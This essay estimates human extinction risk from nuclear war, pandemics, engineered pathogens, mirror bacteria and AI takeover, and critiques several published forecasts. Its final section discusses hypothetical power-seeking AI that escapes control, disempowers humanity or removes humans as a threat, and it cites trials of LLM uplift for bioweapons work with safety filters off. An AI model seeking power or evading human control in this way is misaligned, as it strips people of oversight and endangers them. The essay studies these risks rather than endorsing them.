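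Her turning point gives a rough way to judge the guesses in the table. If there is a 50% chance of extinction once 99.999% of people are dead, then a 1% chance of extinction after a food shortage requires about a 2% chance that the shortage kills that many. An extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 requires a chance of 1 in 5,000, and a risk of one in a million requires 1 in 500,000. Two per cent looks too high, because the worst war in Xia's study leaves enough food for more than half of humanity. But 1 in 500,000 looks too low for a situation that nobody has seen, and the National Academies committee was not asked to consider radioactive fallout. An extinction risk near 1 in 10,000 is easier to defend than 1% or one in a million, although it is still a guess.

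Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving without modern food, water and power, and drew on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that better evidence is scarce because extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so it is deeply uncertain how to estimate its likelihood.

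### Averaging the model with the prior

Replacing 1 in 1,000,000 with 1 in 10,000 raises Grilo's inside-view estimate a hundredfold but his final estimate only tenfold, because the geometric mean of two estimates rises by the square root of the increase in one of them.

The geometric mean is a peculiar way to combine the nuclear model with the curves for past wars, because the higher the model's estimate, the less weight it effectively gets. If we give the two equal weight, the ordinary mean is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, 47 times Grilo's answer of 5.93 × 10⁻¹². To match his answer with a weighted average, we would have to give the nuclear model a weight of only about 1%. If the model's last input were 1 in 100, matching the geometric mean would take a weight of about 1 in 9,000.

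Grilo deliberately defends something like this. He says that the weight a model deserves depends on what it predicts, and that a high extinction risk is inconsistent with the record of past wars. This argument works only if the record has tested the model's prediction. A model that predicted a nuclear famine every ten years would deserve almost no weight, because there has been none since 1945. But the number of people killed in the wars of 1816 to 2014 doesn't depend on whether the last survivors of a famine would die out, so the record hasn't tested that prediction. The record can lower our estimate of how often huge wars begin, and Grilo has already allowed for that in his 1.31%.

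Using 1 in 10,000 for the last link instead of averaging gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about 1 in 180,000 over a century. That is nearly six orders of magnitude above Grilo's prior for war and two below the figure he attributes to Ord.

### Dangers other than famine

Ord has since said that no known scientific pathway leads from an all-out nuclear war with present arsenals to human extinction, although he expects the arsenals to grow. Some people who take existential risk seriously think his estimate for nuclear war overstates the risk of direct extinction. They worry more about how a nuclear war would affect other dangers.

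One such commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* puts the chance that nuclear weapons alone directly cause extinction by 2100 "enough below 0.1%" that he judges work on nuclear risk by the deaths and disruption it could prevent. But he thinks a war fought with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and drone swarms might kill everyone, because each could reach people the others missed. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons for use in a nuclear war.

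Other indirect routes are political. If a war destroyed most of the rich democracies, countries might stop cooperating against other threats, and the remaining power might build advanced AI as it wished and use it to make a dictatorship permanent. A permanent dictatorship would count towards Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century, but not towards an estimate of extinction risk.

To put a number on any of this, we need the difference that the war makes:

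added risk per year = P(all-out war in a year) × [P(catastrophe later if the war happens) − P(catastrophe later if it doesn't)]

If an all-out war means one with more than 1,000 detonations, its chance based on the Metaculus forecasts is 1.31% × 11%, or about 0.14% a year. For indirect effects alone to account for Ord's 10⁻⁵ a year, such a war would have to raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe by only about 0.7 percentage points. But if the total extinction risk from nuclear war, including indirect effects, is Grilo's 5.93 × 10⁻¹², the war must raise the chance of later extinction by less than 1 in 240 million.

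Grilo replies that his prior already includes indirect effects, because the historical data count soldiers who died of disease and hunger. It does include those deaths, but it cannot include the release of an engineered virus or the loss of control over an AI system, since no war in the data could have led to either. He also complains that whenever closer study lowers the estimate for one part of the risk, people move the discussion to a part they understand less well. This happens, and it is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the less understood part is small.

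He says he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule were below 10⁻⁸ this century. The Metaculus forecasts imply about a 10% chance of an all-out war by 2100, so the chance of such a war having this result would have to be below about 1 in 10 million. Historical wars don't support a number that small, and he gives no other evidence for it.

No one has shown that the increase is as large as 0.7 percentage points, and it could be negative. A war that destroyed the factories that make advanced computer chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, and the survivors might be more careful with weapons of every kind.

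The claim about biological weapons would be the easiest to test. One of Grilo's critics told him that a state with a secret arsenal would be far more likely to release it during an all-out war. Grilo asked for evidence, but the critic's reply contained none. Stockpiles, production records and standing orders for what to do after a nuclear attack could provide it. An order to release a contagious agent would be very strong evidence, because a state that never meant to use one would have little reason to write such an order.

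The two world wars are the closest precedents for the political effects of nuclear war. After the first, several European countries became dictatorships, and their leaders started the second. After the second, governments founded the United Nations and rebuilt trade among former enemies. Two cases with opposite outcomes are too few to detect a change as small as 0.7 percentage points.

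## Pandemics, biological weapons and mirror bacteria

Most of Grilo's curves for past wars make extinction look almost impossible, but when he applied a similar method to past epidemics, he got yearly extinction risks as high as 1 in 1,200. His answer to the title question of *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024) was "possibly, at least on priors".

### Epidemic deaths since 1500

Grilo took Marco Marani and colleagues' list of epidemics from 1500 to 2023 and spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over the years it lasted. In the median year, epidemics killed 0.0276% of humanity. In the worst year, 1520, they killed 10.3%, whereas the worst year of conflict since 1400 killed less than 1%. A year in which disease killed everyone would therefore have a death rate only about ten times that of 1520.

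As he had done for conflicts, he fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years:

| Share of humanity killed in the mildest year of the fit | Yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 0.202% | 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.31% | 8.23 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7.30% (worst six years) | 9.76 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7.39% (worst three years) | 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10.1% (worst two years) | 1.46 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The last line is nearly vertical because the two worst years were almost equally bad, and Grilo thinks two years are too few to support any conclusion. The other fits give an annual risk of between about 1 in a million and 1 in 1,200.

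Nine of the ten worst years fall between 1519 and 1578, when diseases from Europe were killing the peoples of the Americas. A reader pointed out, and Grilo agreed, that this exaggerates the natural risk today, because there is no longer a large population that has never been exposed to the diseases of a larger one.

The size of those early disasters also depends on a guess. Grilo had asked Marani how many deaths the list misses and got no answer, so he reused Brecke's guesses about missing conflict deaths, which multiply the deaths of 1520 by almost 16. The correction seems far too large. The corrected entries for 1546, 1547 and 1548, which cover only the Americas, add up to 22% of humanity, or roughly 100 million people. Most historians think fewer people than that lived in the Americas before Columbus. Without the correction, no year in the data would exceed 1.45%, and the extrapolation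 to extinction would be nearly as long as it is for conflicts since 1400.

Grilo finds that the share of humanity killed by epidemics has fallen by about 1% a year since 1500, and he offers this as a reason to doubt that technology is making pandemics worse. About three-fifths of that decline comes from the correction, which multiplies the death tolls of the oldest epidemics by about 16 and leaves those of the newest unchanged.

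Extrapolating from a count without this correction still gives a high figure. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt lists eleven wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about one every fifty years. He finds that events ten times deadlier are about ten times rarer. He doesn't extend this pattern to extinction, but doing so gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, almost the same as the first row of the table.

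Humanity's 200,000 years of survival rule out an annual extinction risk from disease of 2.06 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the past. Defending that figure for today would require showing that crowding and travel have raised the risk to about 18 times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Another reader of Grilo's post, who had analysed the same epidemics, found that a power law with a cutoff fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for the most extreme epidemics.

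Grilo does not believe the high figures either. He guesses that the yearly chance of a natural pandemic causing extinction is below 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than two million times lower than the figure in the first row of the table, an update of 21 bits. He is probably right to lower the estimate a lot, since the worst years come from circumstances that no longer exist. But he gives no calculation for 10⁻¹⁰, and his reason for going below the fitted curve is a causal argument about which populations had been exposed to which diseases. Clare and Greenblatt also offered causal arguments, but for going above the fitted curve for wars.

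### Why disease rarely ends a species

Steinhardt also looked at extinctions of other species. A pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of new ones to infect, so most diseases fade before the last host dies. But according to a review he cites, a pathogen is more dangerous to a species if it can survive for long outside a host, or if it also lives in a second, more common species and keeps spilling over from there.

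Disease rarely drives a species extinct. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) identifies only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island, although disease has also wiped out several amphibian species. Some human populations have come close. After contact with Europeans, the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost 98% of their people and the Massachusett lost 86%. Several diseases often struck these peoples at once, and neither they nor their neighbours had immunity.

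To kill everyone, a disease would also have to reach remote communities and overcome vaccines, treatment and rare genetic resistance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think natural evolution is unlikely to produce such a disease, partly because pathogens often spread less well as they become more lethal. Someone designing a pathogen would not be limited to what evolution is likely to produce. The record of natural epidemics is therefore little guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated separately.

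### From five deaths to five billion

They used three methods, which give these yearly risks:

| Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants in 2008, for engineered pandemics | about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Power law for biological and chemical terrorism | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Power law for war, biological share | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

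The survey's median answer was a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, which the table spreads over 92 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this estimate subjective and unreliable.

For research accidents, they started from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of American research accidentally causing a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. Then they assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". Existential catastrophes include the permanent collapse of civilisation, so the extinction risk would be lower.

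The estimate for terrorism assumes one attack a year and a k of 0.5, so that an attack ten times deadlier is about three times rarer. The chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. They assumed that 10% of those attacks would go on to cause extinction, through the breakdown of society or other indirect effects. For war, they used a k of 0.41, one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons were responsible for the deaths, and the same 10% for the last step:

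0.5 × (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.41) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

The terrorism formula treats every attack as if it killed at least one person. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 in the data they cite, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and the death toll was five. Counting only deadly attacks would make the estimate about 40 times lower. Extrapolating from five deaths to five billion covers nine orders of magnitude, three more than the extrapolation for terrorism in general, so the estimate depends even more on the slope. With the k of 1.4 that Clauset's team found for attacks of all kinds, it would be about 500 million times lower.

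Recorded death tolls from biological warfare are somewhat higher. One Japanese attack in China during World War II started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, which is still five orders of magnitude below five billion.

The 10% for the last step is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own judgement. It is much lower than the two curves imply. Taken literally, both imply that more than 80% of attacks that kill five billion people would kill everyone alive in 2017. Even 10% may be too high, because an attack that killed exactly five billion would have left over two billion alive, and Rodriguez thought extinction very unlikely even with 800 million survivors. If only 1 in 10,000 of these disasters ended in extinction, the estimates would fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for terrorism and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for war. However, Rodriguez was not estimating the risk after a collapse caused by a contagious disease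 that is still spreading among the survivors.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the research and power-law estimates conservative, because past attacks can't reflect technology that doesn't exist yet. They also admit that the estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The two power-law estimates add up to about 1 in 5,000 over a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is around 175 times higher.

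### Thorstad's objections to Ord

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviews all of Ord's support for that figure and finds very little evidence. Ord lists accidental escapes from laboratories, but these involved ordinary pathogens, and the largest death toll in Gryphon Scientific's thousand-page report was 80 million. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and huge stockpiles, but Thorstad cites an expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

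Ord's other main argument is that biotechnology is becoming available to more people and may eventually reach someone who wants to kill everybody. His chief example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the 1990s and tried to make anthrax weapons. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He adds that even if it did, Ord would still have to show that such a group will soon have the means.

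Thorstad also rejects Ord's lower figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord thinks natural disease is unlikely to cause extinction and attributes most of the risk to a permanent collapse of civilisation, but he offers no argument that civilisation would fail to recover. Thorstad ends with Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

Some of Thorstad's arguments drew convincing replies when Grilo reposted *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Thorstad had written that nobody expects 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes answered that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far more lethal than COVID-19. He also argued that we can't predict what amateurs will be able to do in 2085 from studies of amateur biology in 2023. Grilo accepted both points but noted that vaccines and protective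 equipment will also improve by then, and he still found Ord's figure "very ad hoc and opaque".

Thorstad claimed that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord, but his evidence turned out to be a few papers and one panel. The commenter JWS cited a forecasting tournament in which the biology experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%. These experts raised their estimate during the tournament, while superforecasters lowered theirs to 0.01%. Thorstad had mentioned only the superforecasters. Grilo warned that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they may not represent the field. Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on a government advisory board, thought even 1% was much too high. He argued that an attacker would need a sophisticated system to spread the agent, but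 Jeff Kaufman replied that a contagious agent spreads on its own.

Thorstad is right that Ord's book doesn't support its estimate of 1 in 30. But rejecting the book's argument, like rejecting a flawed proof of safety, only returns us to the estimate we had before, and neither side has a good starting estimate for engineered pathogens.

The public record is also a poor guide to what evidence exists. Thorstad complains that he has had trouble getting people to tell him directly what the threat is. Some of them may be unwilling to publish a recipe. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's organisers did not ask for written reasons on the pathogen questions, because writing them down might have been dangerous. If people who know of a plausible route to extinction keep quiet, the lack of a published route has a Bayes factor close to one. Everyone else also cannot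 check whether the 1% estimate has more evidence behind it than the 0.01% estimate.

### What AI adds

Thorstad wanted evidence that new technology will give would-be attackers the means. Since he wrote, researchers have started to measure a small part of this by testing whether large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) help untrained people do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. A randomly chosen half could use the best LLMs of the time, with their biological safety filters off, while the other half had only the internet. Participants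 received training only in safety and how to use an LLM.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. Participants with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

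With only nine successes, the trial can rule out large effects better than small ones. If AI made no difference, about half the people who succeeded should have had it, and the observed split of four with AI and five without would have a probability of 24%. If AI tripled the chance of success, about three-quarters should have had it, and the probability of that split drops to 3.8%. The result therefore favors no effect over a tripling by a Bayes factor of about 6.5, and over a fivefold effect by about 33. It barely distinguishes no effect from a 1.4-fold improvement, which is what Hong and colleagues estimated after pooling all the tasks (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

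Even the top of that range would raise an extinction estimate very little. Suppose novices account for a tenth of the extinction risk from biological attacks. If AI makes them 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the total risk rises by about 4%, and if it makes them 2.62 times as likely, by 16%. If novices accounted for all of the risk, it would rise by a factor of 2.62, which is still only 1.4 bits.

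Amateurs may account for far less of the danger than some people think. Montague (2023) disputes the view that the growing number of disgruntled students and amateur biologists poses most of it, and argues that developing a high-consequence agent would take a large research programme, which intelligence agencies could detect. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term. A trial of novices can't show whether AI would help a state programme design something worse than nature has produced, a question that matters more for extinction. The AI models used in the trial are also more than a year old.

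The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* found a larger effect, but on a different risk. The 46 specialists it surveyed estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

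A fivefold increase is 2.3 bits. The risk of extinction rises by the same factor only if the additional epidemics are as likely to kill everyone as the ones experts already feared. They are probably less likely to, because killing everyone means killing 80,000 times as many people as the survey asked about, and the additional attackers would mostly be less skilled. The trial also gives reason to doubt that a high test score leads to so many more attacks. In a related scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, the specialists thought that tighter safeguards on models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

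AI developers run their own tests to decide when a model needs stricter protection. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 gave people notable help with acquiring biological weapons in Anthropic's trials, which contributed to the company's decision to release the model under a stricter safety level. Earlier trials like these often had only eight to ten participants. A cautious company would also tighten its safeguards in many cases where the real increase in danger was small, so Anthropic's decision is modest evidence about the risk of attacks and very weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Experts still disagree about the risk, which Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes partly to the absence of any large AI-assisted attack so far.

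### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so there are no records of deaths from one. But in December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that such organisms could do irreversible harm, and argued that nobody should create them unless new evidence shows they would be safe.

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have these reversed. It would work like an ordinary bacterium inside, but other organisms' molecules would fit poorly with its own.

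Immune systems depend on that fit. They recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. They also prepare some of their strongest responses by cutting up foreign proteins, using enzymes that work poorly on mirrored ones. A mirror bacterium in the body might therefore multiply without provoking much of an immune response. Outside the body, viruses and microscopic predators keep ordinary bacteria in check, but many of them could not infect or digest a mirrored one. Adamala and her colleagues feared that mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water and infect plants and animals as well as people.

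This would make mirror bacteria an example of both exceptions in Steinhardt's account of extinction, because they could survive outside a host and live in many species. They wouldn't die out when humans became scarce, so people who survived the first wave could not wait for the disease to end, as the survivors of most plagues have done.

The argument persuaded people who had reasons to resist it. Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell, and she and her co-authors wrote that they had been sceptical at first. Scientists rarely conclude that their own research should stop, so their change of mind is stronger evidence than a warning from someone who already opposed the work. But all 38 relied on the same analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 38 independent judgments would be, as with the ten experts who ran one simulation.

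*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, an essay by a non-biologist, also describes a partial change of mind. Its author had previously looked into the subject and doubted that it could lead to a global catastrophe, but found the accompanying 300-page report "tremendously helpful in filling in details of a scenario", though the title shows that some doubt remained.

Critics question several steps in the argument. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. Some nutrients are the same in both forms, but it is uncertain whether a body would supply enough of them for rapid growth. Some immune defences may still work. Mirror-image versions of existing antibiotics should kill mirror bacteria, though treating every plant and animal would be difficult. Adamala and her colleagues agree that a living mirror cell is probably at least a decade away. Ting Zhu, whose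 laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that research on mirror molecules should continue. Such molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Turning the argument into an extinction estimate means multiplying the chance that somebody makes mirror bacteria this century by the chance that they escape and establish themselves and the chance that everyone then dies. Illustrative values of 10%, 10% and 1% give 1 in 10,000. If the first two are right, the last would have to be below one in a million to keep the total under 10⁻⁸ a century, which is Grilo's ceiling for natural pandemics. To be that confident, anyone would need evidence that the immune system copes well with mirrored bacteria, or that the bacteria starve. Researchers can look for some of that evidence by studying mirrored molecules, without building a living cell.

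In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its advice doesn't bind governments. Scientists who agree that nobody should make a living mirror cell still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict.

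## AI takeover, a risk with no death record

No AI system has killed people by seizing power, so there is no record of deaths to extrapolate from. Any base rate has to come from other machines, wars or other species, and those rates differ by many orders of magnitude.

A commenter on *Can a war cause human extinction?* asked Grilo whether the same method would also put the risk from AI close to zero, since AI is a kind of machine and car crashes and factory accidents kill a tiny share of humanity each year. The commenter thought it would be a mistake to class advanced AI with construction machinery, and suspected that people who fear an extinction-level war also have in mind something unlike earlier wars. titotal expects deaths caused by AI itself to be no better as a guide, because there are too few to fit a trend and any trend would describe current AI, while people are worried about what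 comes later.

Grilo agreed that accident statistics can show that cars won't kill everyone, but said they leave out whatever might allow an AI to do so. He thinks the best reference class is the extinction of other species, because advanced AI has more in common with a new species than with a car.

His claim about AI is therefore much narrower than his claim about war. He thinks past wars and terrorist attacks are strong evidence that humans will not go extinct through an AI war or an AI terrorist attack. The greatest danger he sees from AI is that natural selection will favor AIs over humans, though as a utilitarian he doesn't think that would necessarily be bad. He has also put the chance that a malfunctioning AI causes extinction before 2100 at 0.004%. Over 75 years, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about eight million times his prior for war. Getting from 0.004% to Ord's 1 in 10 requires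 a Bayes factor of about 2,800, or between 11 and 12 bits, compared with 34 bits from the war prior.

An AI war is hard to distinguish from natural selection favoring AIs. If AI systems displaced humans by force, that would probably count as a war, but every side in the wars in Grilo's data needed people.

### What new species do to old ones

Grilo's preferred class comes from Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. The background rate is about one extinction per species per million years. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, while humans were spreading over the planet, around 34% of mammals died out, compared with about 4% expected at the background rate. Following a review, Steinhardt attributes most of these losses to humans, with climate change adding to them.

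A loss of 34% in 40,000 years is a rate of

−ln(1 − 0.34) ÷ 40,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

or about 0.1% a century. This is 160 million times Grilo's prior for war, and it requires no argument about AI beyond the choice of class.

But Stone Age hunters took thousands of years to wipe out a species, and people who worry about AI expect it to act much faster. Regardless of how long it took, 34% of mammals eventually died out after humans arrived, which is 340 times the rate per century. Steinhardt raises a similar doubt about his own base rates for human disasters. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if the number of disasters depends on economic growth rather than on time, the next decades should contain far more of them. He hasn't seen this pattern in his data so far.

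Most predators never exterminate their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become rare. Humans could exterminate theirs because they could live on other food, coordinate their hunts and use tools. Mammals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, suffered the fewest losses. Steinhardt's summary is that a species is in danger from a newcomer if it has not adapted to the newcomer and the newcomer can spread without it. Present AI systems still need people to build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, so species extinctions are the right reference class for AI only if that changes.

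Steinhardt notes that AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and be trained to work in groups, abilities that the worst historical killers also had in some form. But no earlier technology has caused a disaster on the scale he studies. He uses a count of past disasters to estimate a 5% base rate, over 25 years, for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points, based on his own judgement.

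Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared several classes at once. He wanted a starting estimate of the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that surpasses humans in general) causes extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Range of rates | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% |
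| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | about 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The means span three orders of magnitude, or about ten bits. Even the lowest is about 17 million times Grilo's prior for war when both are stated per year. But that row isn't independent evidence, because it includes power laws for bioterrorism and biological warfare, which are open to the same doubts as the power laws in earlier estimates of biological risk.

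The row for inventions contains less evidence than it seems to, although it looks the most natural. None of the n earlier inventions caused extinction, but that alone doesn't give a rate. Freitas-Groff therefore adds a standard prior, under which the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). The result is 0.61% if one counts single inventions (n is about 81) and about ten times higher, 6.3%, if one counts broad categories (n is about seven). Another standard prior, Laplace's rule of succession, uses 1 ÷ (n + 2) and nearly doubles both figures.

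Choosing a class also settles part of the dispute in advance. Grouping AI with consumer products assumes that it will remain a tool, while grouping it with invasive species assumes that it will have its own aims and won't need us. Freitas-Groff accepts that people can trade classes back and forth, but thinks it still helps to see which class a high or low estimate depends on. His overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His range for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control is 5% to 60%, so on his figures a loss of control is much more likely than extinction.

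### Everyone or no one

Grilo also tested a high AI estimate against the record of smaller disasters. In a discussion with him, Michael Dickens gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within about ten years and a 30% chance that it would then quickly kill everyone, for a combined chance of 6%. Grilo applied a power law with an exponent of 1.60, the average from studies of battle deaths. Under that law, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity should be 10¹·⁶, or about 40, times as likely as one that kills everyone. Dickens's 6% would then imply a 240% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

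Grilo seems to have used the wrong exponent. The war studies he averaged mostly report α, which is k + 1, but the chance of exceeding a given size depends on k. With a k of 0.6, losing a tenth of humanity is only four times as likely as losing everyone, and the implied chance of losing a tenth in a single decade is 24%, which is alarming but not a contradiction.

Dickens rejected the power law. In the scenario he considers most likely, a superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity at around 1 in 1,000, far below his 6% estimate for extinction. One way he could imagine this smaller catastrophe happening was if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons.

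This position is coherent, because a power law describes processes that can stop at any size, as a war does when one side surrenders. An AI that had decided to remove humans as a threat would have little reason to stop after removing a tenth of them, and would have reason not to start if it couldn't remove them all. But if Dickens is right, the record of smaller AI accidents can neither support nor weaken his 6% estimate, which then depends entirely on his two guesses.

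He made a better point about Grilo's 0.004%. Even someone 99% sure of the model behind that number should let the other 1% dominate. If the remaining 1% goes to models with an average risk of 5%, the total is

(0.99 × 0.004%) + (0.01 × 5%) ≈ 0.054%,

about 13 times Grilo's figure.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The most careful attempt to estimate the risk from causal details is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking, that make plans to reach objectives, and that understand what power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting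 company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their own probabilities:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
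| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

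The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises, which concern the technology, multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, their combined probability is about one-fiftieth of his. They expect powerful AI that is hard to control, but they also expect society to contain it.

Estimates differ most on the fifth premise. Carlsmith himself thinks the world might recover after a trillion dollars of damage. He expects smaller failures first, followed by recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that countries have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power after accidents. His doubts come from climate change, which continues to worsen even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments have discussed it at a high level since the late 1960s. Some developers would also keep using risky systems, which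 would pressure careful ones to do the same. Moving from 5% to 40% on this premise takes a Bayes factor of about 13, or 3.7 bits, so a few good historical studies of how societies respond to warnings might settle much of the disagreement.

No study could do the same for the sixth premise, which is partly a question of values. Someone who expects AI rulers to create a good future will give it a low probability even if she agrees with Carlsmith about every event. The premise also covers permanent loss of power that people may survive, as chimpanzees have, so the risk of extinction is lower than his 5% by an amount he doesn't calculate.

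Rapid progress in AI bears mainly on the first two premises. If both were certain, Carlsmith's product would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%, an increase of about one bit. Someone who has watched AI improve faster than expected since 2021 therefore has a reason to roughly double his original estimate, but would need evidence about control and society's response to raise it much further.

### Multiplying guesses

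Multiplying the six numbers is correct as long as each is a conditional probability. To show how this can go wrong, titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been wrong.

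The trouble is that passing one stage is evidence about the next. Suppose half of such candidates are strong and survive each stage with a probability of 90%, while the other half are weak and survive each with 10%. An average candidate then has a 50% chance at the first stage, as Silver assumed. But the chance of surviving all six is

(0.5 × 0.9⁶) + (0.5 × 0.1⁶) ≈ 27%,

and not 1.6%. After the first few stages almost all the weak candidates have gone, and anyone still in the race is probably strong.

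The same could be true of AI. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have failed to keep them under control, so a forecaster who pictures today's world when judging the fifth premise will give too low a probability. Carlsmith identifies this mistake. The superforecasters may have made it when they answered 5%, or they may have pictured the damaged world accurately and still expected governments to act. Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six answers. That can happen if forecasters who give high answers to one premise also give high answers to others, because multiplying the group's figures doesn't account for that correlation.

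Carlsmith also suspects that the number of premises affects the result. People are reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, and ten steps at 90% bring the total down to 35%. His argument has six premises, but it could have more or fewer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges the argument and adds a precondition that some systems can distinguish training from use. One reviewer of Carlsmith's argument would reverse it, treating survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right, and his own three-step version gave a risk of over 77%.

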